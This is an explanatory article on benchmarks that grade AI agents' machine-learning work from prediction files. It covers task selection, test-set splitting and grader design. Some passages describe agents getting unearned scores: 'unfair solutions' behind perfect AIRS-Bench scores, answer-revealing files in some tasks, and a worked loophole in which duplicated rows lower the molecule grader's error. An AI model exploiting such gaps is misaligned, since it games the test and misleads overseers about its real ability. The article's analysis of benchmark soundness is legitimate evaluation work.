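# Benchmarks that grade AI agents on machine-learning tasks from their prediction files

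## What these benchmarks are and where they came from

Machine-learning engineering benchmarks for AI agents test whether a language model, working on its own at a computer, can build a predictive model from data. Each task provides a written description, a set of examples with known answers, and a second set without answers. The agent writes and runs code to train a model, then saves a prediction for every example in the second set. A program scores those predictions against the hidden answers, so nobody has to read the agent's code to grade the work. The best-known benchmark of this kind is MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024 with 75 tasks adapted from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions.

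### One task from start to finish

One of the easier MLE-bench tasks comes from a Kaggle competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs. The original competitors had 17,500 labelled photographs to learn from and 4,000 unlabelled ones to predict labels for. Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a competition ends, so Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made a new test set for *MLE-bench* from the labelled photographs. They kept the test set's share at about 19%, as in the original competition, which gives the agent about 14,200 labelled photographs to learn from and about 3,300 to predict labels for.

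The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with fixed hardware and, in the standard setup, a limit of 24 hours. Its instructions give the locations of a data folder and a file containing the text of the competition's web page. Working on its own, the agent typically looks through the data, writes a script that trains an image classifier, runs it, reads the output, fixes any errors and tries other approaches. It then runs its chosen model on the unlabelled photographs and writes the results to submission.csv. This prediction file is a table with one row per photograph, giving the photograph's identifier and the estimated probability that it shows a cactus. The attempt fails if the file is not in the required folder at the end.

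During the run, the agent can send its prediction file as often as it likes to a program that checks whether the format is valid but gives no score. After the run, a program called the grader checks the file and scores it against the hidden answers. Chan and colleagues then look up where that score would have placed on the leaderboard of the original human competition.

The agent may not look up other people's solutions or fill in the predictions from its own knowledge. A separate model has to produce them. Otherwise, a language model that had memorised the answers could write them down without doing any engineering.

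### Learning from labelled examples

The cactus task is an instance of supervised learning, in which a computer learns a rule from examples labeled with the right answers. A "model" here is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the function's outputs move closer to the known labels. Each task involves two models. A language model drives the agent, and the agent builds a predictive model, which is usually much smaller. The grader receives only the predictive model's output.

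A model can do very well on its training examples and badly on new ones because it has fitted accidents of the training data, which is called overfitting. The usual way to guard against this is to hold back some labelled data as a validation set, train on the rest, and measure performance on the held-back part. In the cactus task, an agent might set aside 2,000 labelled photographs for this. But an agent that tries two hundred variants and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so its estimate of how well the model performs will tend to be too high. Benchmarks therefore use a separate test set, whose answers stay hidden from the agent, only for the final score.

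The score also depends on the evaluation metric, the formula that turns predictions and correct answers into one number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but a useless model can still have high accuracy. If three quarters of the photographs contain a cactus, a model that always answers "cactus" is 75% accurate. Many competitions instead use the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one (ties count half). Suppose two cactus photographs get predictions of 0.9 and 0.4, and two empty ones get 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a cactus photograph with an empty one, and the cactus photograph has the higher prediction in three of them, so the area is 0.75. The model that always answers "cactus" ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as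 guessing.

When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, a common metric is root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Unlike accuracy, it is better when lower. The 74 Kaggle tasks in *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) use 18 different metrics, which makes it awkward to average results across tasks.

### Agents, scaffolds and seeds

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that prompts the model, runs the code it writes and decides what to try next. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's job into three decisions: which earlier solution to build on, how to prompt for a new version, and which solution to submit at the end.

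An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. Chan and colleagues ran the language model GPT-4o in three scaffolds and compared the medal rate, the share of attempts whose score would have won at least a bronze medal on the Kaggle leaderboard. The rate was 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions; 4.4% with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold; and 0.8% with MLAB, the scaffold from the earlier MLAgentBench. A score on one of these benchmarks therefore reflects the model and the scaffold together, and crediting the model alone ignores a factor that changed the medal rate about tenfold in this comparison.

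Scores also depend on chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same agent can win a medal on one run and crash on the next, so researchers repeat each task and call each repeat a seed, after the number that starts a random-number generator. MLE-bench results usually come from three seeds per task and are reported as a mean with a standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. With AIDE, GPT-4o scored 8.7% with a standard error of 0.5 over 36 seeds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.6% with a standard error of 1.8 over three. The 1.1-point gap is smaller than the second standard error, so these results give no good reason to rank one model above the other.

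### Kaggle and its format

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) reports that Kaggle's public archive recorded 11,930 competitions and 18.7 million submissions by July 2026. In the classic format, a host such as a company or research group posts a problem, labelled data, unlabelled test data and a metric. Competitors upload prediction files, often with a limit of five a day, and see their results on a public leaderboard.

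That public leaderboard covers only part of the test data. Kaggle also scores every submission on the rest and hides that score until the deadline. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, competitors can pick two submissions as their final entries. The hidden scores of those entries determine the private leaderboard, the winners and the medals. Top finishers receive bronze, silver or gold, with cut-offs that depend on the number of competitors.

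The split exists because competitors can also overfit to the leaderboard. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes an extreme case, the M5 competition, where entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales. Many leading teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05, assuming that sales would rise in June as they had in earlier years. Sales did not rise in June 2016, and some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, while others who had not scaled their forecasts this way climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. Across competitions, Bönisch and Losaria find that a participant's score typically shifts by 5–10% of the range of public scores when the private leaderboard appears. Chan and colleagues also saw overfitting to public leaderboards, and they compare agents with the private one. Their agents get no public score to tune against,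 so in that respect they work with less feedback than the human competitors had.

Yao's analysis of 444,698 Kaggle participations offers some evidence that the rankings measure skill rather than mostly luck. Before the release of ChatGPT, an entrant with one medal from the past year was expected to finish 10–12 percentile points higher than an entrant with none. Medals older than a year predicted almost nothing, so a medal seems to reflect current form more than lasting ability. Current form is arguably the right measure for comparing an agent with the people who entered a particular competition.

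Jing and colleagues describe the difficulty of finding tasks that are complex enough to resemble real work but have results that are simple to verify. Finished Kaggle competitions meet both demands, which helps explain why benchmark makers used them. Each competition also comes with a record of how well hundreds or thousands of people did. Agents can use any method, because the grader needs only their predictions.

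Kaggle itself has largely abandoned this format. Yao counts 26 medal-eligible competitions in 2016 that took uploaded predictions and none that took code. In 2024, three took predictions and 24 took code. In a code competition, the entrant submits a program and Kaggle runs it on data the entrant has never seen, which catches methods that do not generalise. An uploaded prediction file does not provide this check. MLE-bench includes some code competitions but converts them all to the older format, so its agents have the test inputs throughout the run. After the conversion, grading is uniform and takes few resources, but readers cannot tell from the score alone how an agent arrived at its predictions.

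### From MLAgentBench to AIRS-Bench

The first of these benchmarks was MLAgentBench, which Huang, Vora and colleagues presented in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* at a workshop in December 2023. Its 13 tasks ranged from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small labelled pictures, to BabyLM, a research challenge on training language models with little text. The agent received a working baseline solution and succeeded if it improved on the baseline's performance by at least 10%. An agent built on GPT-4 succeeded almost 90% of the time on well-established datasets, about 10% on Kaggle challenges too recent to have been in the model's training data, and never on BabyLM. The drop on newer tasks could equally mean that the models relied on memory or that the newer tasks were harder, and 13 tasks are too few to tell which. *MLAgentBench*, the version published the following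 year (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), reports an average success rate of 37.5% for the best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus.

The 10% rule had its own weakness, because a task's difficulty depended on how good a baseline the benchmark's makers supplied. Two benchmarks in the autumn of 2024 dropped the baseline code and had agents start from nothing. For DSBench, released in September, Jing and colleagues went through 648 Kaggle competitions and kept the 74 whose files fitted a simple template, which let a script split each labelled dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing. DSBench also contains 466 questions about financial data from ModelOff, a spreadsheet-modelling contest, but these ask for answers rather than a trained model. Chan and colleagues announced MLE-bench on October 10. They had adapted its 75 competitions by hand, which let them include unusual data formats that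 the DSBench template excluded. The tasks include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and detecting ink in scans of ancient scrolls, and the original competitions had offered a total of $1.9 million in prizes. The best agent at launch, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, had a medal rate of 16.9%.

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *MLE-Dojo* to train agents as well as test them. They pooled 68 competitions from MLE-bench, 74 from DSBench and 75 newly prepared ones, then removed duplicates, leaving just over 200. Of these, 150 are for training, where developers can improve an agent's underlying language model by rewarding the agent for better scores, and 50 are for evaluation. For the evaluation set, they preferred competitions that earlier benchmarks had used. Because MLE-Dojo and MLE-bench share much of their material, gains on the two are not independent evidence of progress.

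*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, takes its 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers instead of Kaggle, in areas such as language modelling, bioinformatics and time-series forecasting. As in earlier benchmarks, the agent gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours with one powerful graphics processor, and it produces a submission.csv. Its score is compared with the best published result for the task instead of a competition leaderboard. In February 2026, agents beat that result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. By March, a newer agent, described in *AIRA_2* (2026), had exceeded the recorded best on 11 of the 20, six of them with models trained from scratch and no outside data.

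### Why developers wanted such tests

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could carry out the experimental loop of research, and Jing and colleagues wanted to know whether they could do the work of a data scientist. The motive behind MLE-bench had more to do with safety. In 2023 and 2024, the leading AI companies published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research, and commit the company to stronger safeguards if a model acquires them. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a possible measure of model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

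Chan and colleagues worried that an agent able to improve its own training code might advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone can work out how to keep the results safe. A company would want warning before its models gained that ability. Chan and colleagues thought that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks, but their experiments did not test whether competition skill transfers that well. They asked for further evaluations closer to the daily work of people who train large language models.

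## How a competition becomes an offline task

Kaggle's archive contains thousands of finished competitions. Before one can become a benchmark task, someone has to judge whether it is still worth solving, find or create test data with known answers, and write a scoring program that runs outside Kaggle. Chan and colleagues did this by hand for every MLE-bench task. Their decisions affect how hard the tasks are and how fairly anyone can compare an agent with the original competitors.

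### Choosing the competitions

The team began with the 5,673 completed competitions that Kaggle's public archive listed in May 2024. About 90% were Community Competitions, whose quality Kaggle vets less strictly. Excluding those left 586, which the team screened by hand. They chose 75 for the benchmark, and at least two engineers checked each one. They set aside seven more for development, so that developers can try out their agents without tuning them to the 75 benchmark tasks.

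The team used nine criteria to select competitions. Winning a medal had to require skills that matter in modern machine learning. The description had to be complete enough to work from, with no crucial details found only in Kaggle's discussion forum. The team also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, because language models are more likely to have been trained on them.

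The other six criteria are practical. The competition had to be over, so that its data and rules would not change. Its metric had to be computable on a local machine, all its data had to come from Kaggle, and its licence had to allow reuse. The final entry had to be a table of predictions or, in a code competition, a program that writes one. The training and test data had to come from the same distribution, meaning that they differ only by chance.

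Part of the training data can replace a missing test set only if that last condition holds. Applied strictly, the condition also excludes competitions that check whether a model still works when conditions change, such as when the training scans come from one hospital and the test scans from another. Models in everyday use often face such changes, and MLE-bench probably tests for them less than Kaggle as a whole does.

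### How complex the tasks are

Chan and colleagues gave each competition a complexity level based on their estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The table below shows the medal rates of three agents at each level. GPT-4o and o1-preview ran in the AIDE scaffold in 2024. MLEvolve, an agent from February 2026, uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its results come from the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues keep in the benchmark's code repository.

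| Complexity | Engineer's time | Tasks | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 2 hours | 22 | 19.0% | 34.3% | 80.3% |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | 3.2% | 8.8% | 57.9% |
| High | over 10 hours | 15 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 42.2% |

All three agents do best on the low-complexity tasks, but the two agents from 2024 won medals slightly more often on high-complexity tasks than on medium ones. One possible reason is that the levels estimate the work behind a sensible solution, while a medal depends on how well the other entrants did. The levels are also judgements rather than timed measurements. The team made them from the viewpoint of an engineer working in 2024 and expects it may have to revise them as AI capabilities advance.

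The 22 low-complexity tasks also form a smaller version of the benchmark, MLE-bench Lite. Their datasets take up 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set, which needs about two days to download and prepare. Within Lite, a task on recognising skin cancer accounts for 116 GB, while one on spotting insults in online comments needs only 2 MB. An engineer could produce a sensible solution to any Lite task in under two hours, so a Lite score gives little information about how an agent would handle longer projects.

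### The parts of a task

An MLE-bench task consists of a description, a dataset, grading code and a leaderboard. The description is the text of the Kaggle competition's "Overview" and "Data" pages. The team wrote the grading code themselves, following the metric in the description. The leaderboard is a copy of the competition's private leaderboard, which they saved between May and August 2024.

Because the description comes straight from Kaggle, parts of it no longer apply. For example, an agent predicting the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule still reads about a first prize of $12,500 and a deadline in August 2019. More importantly, a description may give the wrong number of training examples or require a program instead of a prediction file.

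Chan and colleagues deal with this through general instructions that override the description wherever the two conflict. The agent learns from them that it is taking part in MLE-bench, an offline version of Kaggle, and that every task requires a prediction file, whatever form submissions took in the original competition. It also learns that the data may differ slightly from the description, because the team split the data into training and test sets themselves, and that plagiarising another person's solution leads to disqualification. The scaffold adds details of the hardware and the time limit, and it updates the agent on the time and steps remaining during the run.

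### Cutting a new test set

The team kept the original test sets for four tasks (one about insults, two about toxic comments and one about labelling sounds) because the original test answers are now public. For most of the others, the team had to take a new test set from the labelled training examples, as with the cactus photographs.

By default they moved 10% of the training examples into a new test set. The agent trains on the remaining 90%, so it has somewhat less data than the human competitors had. They used a different share when 10% would have made the test set too large or too small. A competition on predicting New York taxi fares had 55 million training rows and only 9,914 test rows. Taking 10% would have made a test set of 5.5 million rows, so they took 9,914 rows instead. A competition on cleaning up scanned documents had only 144 training images, so they took 20%.

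Other exceptions concern which examples go into the test set. In a competition to predict how lung function declines in people with pulmonary fibrosis, the training data contain repeated measurements from 176 patients. The team moved 10% of the patients, with all of their data, to the test set. If it had picked rows at random, many patients would have had measurements in both the training and test sets. A model could then have scored well by filling in gaps between values in its training data, which would not help a doctor with a new patient.

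A random split can cause a similar problem when the task is to predict later events. The clothing company H&M supplied 733 days of purchases for a competition on recommending products, and the original test covered the next seven days. The team used the last seven days of the training period as the new test set. If they had selected test purchases at random, the agent could have learned from purchases made after the ones it had to predict.

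Some original competitions mixed the two approaches. In a task on outlining organs in abdominal scans, some patients appeared only in the test set, while others had their earlier scans in the training set and later ones in the test set. The team reproduced this by moving all scans from some patients to the new test set, along with any scans taken after the fourth day from the rest. Writing rules like these requires understanding where the data came from and what the original organisers wanted to test.

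### Are the new test sets comparable?

An agent's medal depends on how its score on the new test set compares with human scores on the old one. To test whether the two sets were similar, Chan and colleagues checked that the sample submission received a similar score on both. The sample submission is a file of placeholder predictions that Kaggle supplies to show the format. In the molecule competition, for example, it contains 0.0 in every row. They also report that top submissions, which they call "gold", gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

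The sample-submission check can catch some errors. If the target values in the new test set were much larger than in the old one, a file of zeros would score noticeably worse. But the check cannot detect blurrier photographs or noisier recordings, because placeholder predictions do not depend on the inputs. With some metrics, a matching score is no evidence that the sets are alike. For example, a file that gives every item the same prediction has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5 on any test set.

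Chan and colleagues expect scores to be comparable with the leaderboard "especially on average". That claim is reasonable across 75 tasks but weaker for any single task, and they acknowledge in their conference slides that comparisons with the human results are not like for like.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. A competition on marking structures in images of kidney tissue had eight labelled images, and the team moved three of them into the new test set, compared with about ten in the original test set. Each image contains many pixels to label, but pixels from one piece of tissue resemble each other, so the score still depends heavily on which three images the team chose. The agent also has only five labelled images to learn from, while the human entrants had eight. In the competition on reading ancient scrolls, the new test set has only one sample, and two remain for training.

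In a less extreme case, a task on brain tumours started with 585 labelled patients, so the 10% rule gives a test set of about 59. If a model were right for 60% of patients in general, its measured accuracy on 59 of them would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The model could therefore win or lose a medal by luck when the human scores are close together.

In the benchmark's repository, Chan and colleagues list three low-complexity competitions in which the top and median scores are almost the same. In these competitions, a slightly easier or harder test set could move an agent between the middle of the field and the medals.

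### Faults in the prepared data

The repository also lists known problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. Three are listed because of their crowded leaderboards. In four others, the agent can read files that reveal the answers, a problem discussed in a later section. In the remaining four, the team's scripts prepared the data incorrectly, and two of these show how a split can be faulty without revealing any answers.

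The first error is in a competition on recognising short spoken commands. The test set should contain only speakers who are absent from the training data, but the script put recordings of the same people in both. A model can then learn how a particular person pronounces "left" and use that on the test, so its score overstates how well it would understand a new speaker. The sample-submission check could not have caught this, because placeholder predictions get the same score whoever is speaking.

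The same script also mistakenly gave the test answers many more distinct labels than they should have. An agent that follows the description and uses only the permitted labels will get every example with an extra label wrong. This fault lowers scores, while the shared speakers raise them, and nobody has published an estimate of the combined effect. Scores on this task are therefore hard to compare with the human leaderboard.

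In the molecule competition, entrants needed the three-dimensional structure of each molecule to make good predictions, and Kaggle supplied the structures of both training and test molecules in a table, structures.csv. A GitHub user, jvpoulos (2025), found in *Fix champs-scalar-coupling to include test molecule structures* that the MLE-bench script removed the test molecules from this table. An agent could learn how structure affects the magnetic interaction, but the table lacked the structures of the molecules it had to make predictions for. Some agents may still have had access to those structures, because the original data also included a folder with one structure file per molecule, and the report concerns only the table.

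After repairing the script, jvpoulos trained a simple model on a quarter of the data. It scored 0.58 on a metric where lower is better, compared with −0.95 for the median human entry and −1.90 for a bronze medal. The metric is an average of logarithms, so the model's typical error was about 12 times the bronze-medal entry's. The test confirms that the repaired task runs, but it does not show how much the missing structures worsened an agent's score, because there is no matching score from before the repair.

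A maintainer of the benchmark agreed that the script was wrong but did not adopt the repair, because changing the tasks would have made new results incomparable with those already on the leaderboard. Chan and colleagues plan to release the repairs together in a second version, and until then they ask developers to keep including the faulty tasks in their totals. This is fair to the agents, which all face the same faults, but the faults still affect the comparison with humans, who competed on the correct data.

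### Preparing competitions automatically

MLE-bench took a lot of skilled work to build and still has faults, so other groups have looked for faster ways to make tasks. The script that prepared the *DSBench* competitions needs only a training file, a test file and a sample submission. *DSBench* rejected about as large a share of competitions as MLE-bench did, but usually because of their file format rather than their quality or relevance.

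A script like this takes little compute to run and is easy for others to repeat. But applying the same 80/20 split to every competition rules out choices such as keeping a patient's measurements on the same side of the split or testing on the final week. The fixed share can also produce small test sets. The smallest DSBench task has 200 training examples, so its test set has at most 50.

More recent work replaces the fixed script with language models, which can handle more formats. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a group of agents that select old Kaggle competitions, turn them into tasks with hidden test sets, check the results and repair errors. People still review the finished tasks and remove any with unresolved problems in the labels or scoring. The tasks are meant for training agents, which requires far more tasks than a benchmark does, so the human work per task matters more.

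### Taking tasks from research papers

AIRS-Bench, by Lupidi and colleagues, uses the training and test sets that researchers already use rather than creating new test sets. It defines a task as a combination of a problem, a dataset and a metric. One task, for instance, consists of mathematical word problems from a public dataset called SVAMP. The agent's target is the best published accuracy, 94.2%, though it does not see this figure.

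The team found candidates on Papers with Code, a website that collected the best published results for each dataset. They required a best result from 2020 or later, then checked by hand that the number matched the paper and that the paper used the same metric and data. If they found a better result elsewhere, they used that instead. They built about 100 tasks this way and selected 20, from 17 papers, to keep the benchmark manageable.

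The agent and the researchers face exactly the same test examples, so the comparison does not depend on a new split being similar to the old one. The problems are also closer to current research than those in many Kaggle competitions. However, the test answers are usually public. The benchmark's scripts remove them from the agent's files, but the agent could still find them online, or its language model could have memorized them. *AIRA_2* reports runs with perfect scores on AIRS-Bench, which it usually attributes to "unfair solutions".

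The best published result can also be easier to beat than it sounds. One of the four tasks on which agents beat it in February 2026 was forecasting demand for shared rides, where the published result came from a general forecasting model that its developers had not trained on that dataset. The agent trained a small model specifically for the task and did slightly better. Another task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had trained a single standard language model and reached 90.5% accuracy, while the agent combined two models and reached 93.1%. Combining models is routine on Kaggle, where hundreds of people may be competing for the last fraction of a percent, but researchers have less reason to try it when their paper is making a different point.

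Lupidi and colleagues found it increasingly difficult to track the best results because so many papers appear and no single site records them all. They also say human checking is the main obstacle to adding more tasks.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller benchmark that uses even better-known datasets, which MLE-bench's screening criteria were meant to exclude. It gives agents seven standard research problems, including forecasting transformer temperatures and sorting news articles by topic. Agents submit trained models instead of prediction files. They cannot change the scripts that prepare the data and calculate the score, and each task takes at most two hours. This makes the benchmark cheap and easy to extend. Four of the seven tasks use the validation set for the final score, so an agent can choose its best model using the same examples that later determine its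 result, which inflates the score.

### Letting language models invent the tasks

Kaggle competitions and research papers are in limited supply. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from raw datasets and uses language models to design a competition around each one. One agent explores the dataset and proposes up to three prediction problems. A second writes the description, the metric and the script that creates the test set, and a third converts everything into a standard format. *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling* describes a similar system that first chooses a research topic and then looks for a real dataset to match.

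MLE-Smith then checks each task in three ways. A program confirms that the necessary files exist and the scripts run. A language model checks the task for missing information, unsuitable metrics and leaked answers. Finally, an agent tries to solve it, and the task passes only if the agent does better than a trivial solution and the metric separates good methods from bad ones. Out of 807 tasks from 300 datasets, 606 passed. Each task took about seven minutes to create, the trial run usually added less than ten minutes, and the average cost was $0.78.

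To test the quality of the generated tasks, Qiang and colleagues ran eight language models on 50 of them and on 50 tasks from MLE-Dojo, which come from human-designed competitions. They gave each model an Elo rating on each set, calculated from its wins and losses against the other models. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the generated tasks can distinguish strong models from weak ones. But the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most reasonable sets of tasks would rank models that differ so much in ability similarly. The order did change among closely matched models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of o4-mini on the human-designed tasks and behind it on the generated ones.

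A generated task also has no human leaderboard, so it can show that one agent is better than another but not whether either would have won a medal. And a high correlation across 50 tasks does not show that each one is sound. The agent that writes the splitting script receives several useful rules, such as renaming files whose names reveal the answer and making sure that every category in the test set also appears in the training set. But it is told only to divide the data "appropriately" when choosing test examples, with no mention of patients, speakers or dates. If it put the same speakers in both sets, the trial run would be unlikely to expose the mistake, because the overlap makes the task easier.

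## How a prediction file is matched to the answers and graded

The MLE-bench grader reads only an agent's prediction file, although the agent may work for 24 hours and write thousands of lines of code. The grader must check that the file is valid, match each prediction to the corresponding answer and calculate the competition's metric. Each competition has its own grading code, and the graders differ in which mistakes they catch.

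### From the file to a score

The grader looks for the file at a fixed path, /home/submission/submission.csv, and the checks that follow depend on the competition. In a steganography competition, for example, entrants had to predict which photographs contain hidden data. Its grader loads the agent's file and the answers as two tables and checks that they have the same number of rows. It then checks that the agent's table has an Id column, which links each prediction to a test item, and a Label column, which holds the predictions. Next, it sorts both tables by Id and checks that the identifiers match line by line. Finally, it checks that every prediction is a number and that none is missing. A file that fails any of these checks gets no score.

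The metric here is a variant of the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of photographs with hidden messages that a model finds against its false-alarm rate. The part of the curve up to a share of 40% counts double, which favours models that find some hidden messages with very few false alarms. The MLE-bench team started from a Kaggle user's code and fixed errors that could give parts of the curve the wrong weight or skip them. Because the benchmark has its own grading code, an agent's score and a human entrant's score can come from slightly different calculations.

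Finally, the grader writes a report containing the score, the scores needed for the median and for each medal, and whether lower scores are better for this metric. Separate yes-or-no fields record whether the file existed, whether it was valid, and whether it beat the median or won a medal. The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own version of the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, which by default returns only whether the file was valid, whether it scored above the median, and whether it won any medal. From these results alone, a reader cannot tell an agent that narrowly missed the median from one that came last.

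### Matching each prediction to its item

A prediction file can pass every check and still assign predictions to the wrong items. Suppose the test set has four items, numbered 101 to 104, with correct labels 1, 0, 1 and 0. The model predicts 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Both positive items have higher predictions than both negative ones, so the area under the ROC curve is 1.0.

Now suppose that the agent's code writes the identifiers in the order 101, 103, 102, 104 but leaves the predictions in their old order. Item 103, which is positive, now has the prediction 0.2, and item 102, which is negative, has 0.8. The positive item still has the higher prediction in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the score falls to 0.75, even though the model has not changed. All four identifiers are present and all four predictions are valid numbers, so a grader has no reason to reject the file.

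Moving whole rows is different, because each prediction stays next to its identifier. The table shows the three files as the agent would save them, with each file's scores from two graders. One grader matches rows by identifier, and the other compares lines with answers in order, starting with line 1 and answer 1.

| | Correct file | Only identifiers moved | Whole rows moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 101, 0.9 | 101, 0.9 | 101, 0.9 |
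| Line 2 | 102, 0.2 | 103, 0.2 | 103, 0.8 |
| Line 3 | 103, 0.8 | 102, 0.8 | 102, 0.2 |
| Line 4 | 104, 0.1 | 104, 0.1 | 104, 0.1 |
| Score, matched by identifier | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Score, matched by position | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Human competitors run into both problems. In a 2024 competition on finding human settlements in Mexico, nymfree (2024, *LB score no better than random guesses ~0.5*) reported a neural network that reached an area under the curve of 0.81 in local tests but about 0.5 on the leaderboard. Nymfree had not converted the identifiers with the file the organisers supplied, so the predictions were attached to more or less random items, and even a good model would have scored no better than guessing.

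In *Task 3 Submission requires ordering by ‘image’ column*, Andrey, an entrant in a skin-imaging challenge, found that sorting the rows by image name made the score almost five times as high, without changing the prediction for any image. The organisers replied that they had assumed a certain order without telling entrants. Some competition platforms avoid this problem by requiring the rows to be in the same order as in a template.

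Both entrants noticed the problem because they could see their submissions' scores. An MLE-bench agent can't see its submission's score, so it might finish its run with a good validation score and a scrambled prediction file. The agent could guard against this by saving its validation predictions with the same code that writes the final file, then reading them back and scoring them. If the score is much worse than before, the fault is in the code that writes the file, not in the model.

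### MLE-bench uses both kinds of matching

On Kaggle, a competition's host writes a scoring function that receives the answers, the entrant's predictions and the name of the identifier column. Kaggle aligns the rows by identifier before it calls the function, and suggests in its template that hosts then delete the identifier column.

MLE-bench leaves the matching to each competition's grader. Most of the graders compared below use identifiers, but they do so in different ways.

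| Competition | How the grader matches rows | What happens if an identifier appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| Steganography | sorts by identifier and compares line by line | rejects the file |
| Neck fractures | sorts by identifier and compares line by line | rejects the file |
| Harmful brain activity | checks that both tables have the same identifiers, then sorts | rejects the file |
| Magnetic interactions in molecules | joins each prediction to the answer with the same identifier | accepts the file and counts both predictions |
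| Organs in abdominal scans | by position for 40% of the score, by identifier for the rest | does not check |

The grader for abdominal scans is the exception. Agents have to outline three organs in each image, and 40% of the score depends on how well each outline overlaps with the correct one. For this part, the grader matches rows to answers by their order in the file, without comparing identifiers. If an agent saved perfect outlines in a different order, the grader would compare them with the wrong organs or patients. The other 60% depends on the distance between the predicted and correct shapes in three dimensions. The grader sorts the images by identifier before calculating this distance, so row order should not affect it as long as all the images are the same size.

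An agent that fills in the sample submission from top to bottom will probably keep the rows in order and avoid this problem. But the usual rules don't state that order matters, and an agent that has learned from other tasks that it can safely reorder whole rows would be wrong here.

### Repeated, missing and malformed rows

The simplest check is to count the rows. In *Submission denied*, James describes a competition entry that the platform rejected because it had 312 rows instead of 775. The entrant had made predictions for 312 validation samples but overlooked 463 test samples. A row count catches this error, but not a file in which one identifier is missing and another appears twice, so the grader also has to compare the identifiers.

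The molecule grader has the opposite gap. It checks that the file and the answers contain the same set of identifiers, but not that each identifier appears only once. When it joins the two tables, every extra copy of a prediction adds another row to the calculation. The score is based on the average error, so an agent could improve it by repeating predictions that are likely to be accurate. Suppose two pairs of atoms have errors of 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.5. If the file contains nine copies of the better prediction, the average falls to 0.18. On this competition's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, the score improves from about −0.69 to −1.71. The agent does not know its errors on the test set, but it could use validation data to learn which kinds of pairs are easiest to predict. The grader could reject files with repeated predictions by also checking the number of rows.

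Agents often depend on error messages to repair a rejected file, and some of these messages are misleading. If a file for the molecule competition contains identifiers that don't belong, the grader correctly rejects it. But the error message lists missing identifiers instead of the unexpected ones, so the list is empty. The neck-fracture grader checks that every prediction lies between 0 and 1 before it checks for missing values. A missing value fails the range check, so the agent receives a message about the range and may look for a number that is too large.

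Some graders reject a file over small numerical differences. In the competition on harmful brain activity, the agent predicts probabilities for six categories, and their sum, rounded to five decimal places, must equal 1. If an agent gives all six the same probability and writes each as 0.167, the sum is 1.002 and the grader rejects the whole file. Writing the probabilities to more decimal places solves the problem.

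An empty cell can also be a legitimate answer. In the abdominal scans, it means that the organ does not appear in that image, which is often correct. The grader therefore cannot distinguish a deliberate blank from one left by a program that crashed halfway through. The file is still valid after a crash, but the blanks lose points on every image where the organ is present.

### Several rows per item, and images as text

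A test item can have more than one row in the prediction file. In the neck-fracture competition, each patient has eight rows: one for each of the seven neck vertebrae and one for the probability of any fracture. The identifier joins the patient's code and the name of the vertebra with an underscore. The grader splits it there and puts each patient's eight predictions on a single line.

Of the eight predictions, the overall one has seven times the weight of the one for a single vertebra, and an actual fracture has twice the weight of a healthy bone. For a patient without fractures, the overall prediction accounts for half of the total weight. Mixing up two identifiers that belong to the same patient can therefore worsen the score considerably if one is for the overall prediction.

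Other competitions put a lot of information into one cell. When the task is to find vehicles and pedestrians in three-dimensional data, the cell contains a text string that lists every object in a scene, with its position, its size and the model's confidence. When the task is to outline something in an image, the agent usually writes a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the object. A mask can cover hundreds of thousands of pixels, so competitions compress it with run-length encoding, which lists the starting pixel and length of each run of marked pixels.

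In a five-by-five-pixel image with pixels numbered from left to right along each row, the text "3 2 8 2" marks two pixels starting at number 3 and two starting at number 8. Pixels 3 and 4 are in the top row, and pixels 8 and 9 are directly below them, so the mask is a small square near the top right.

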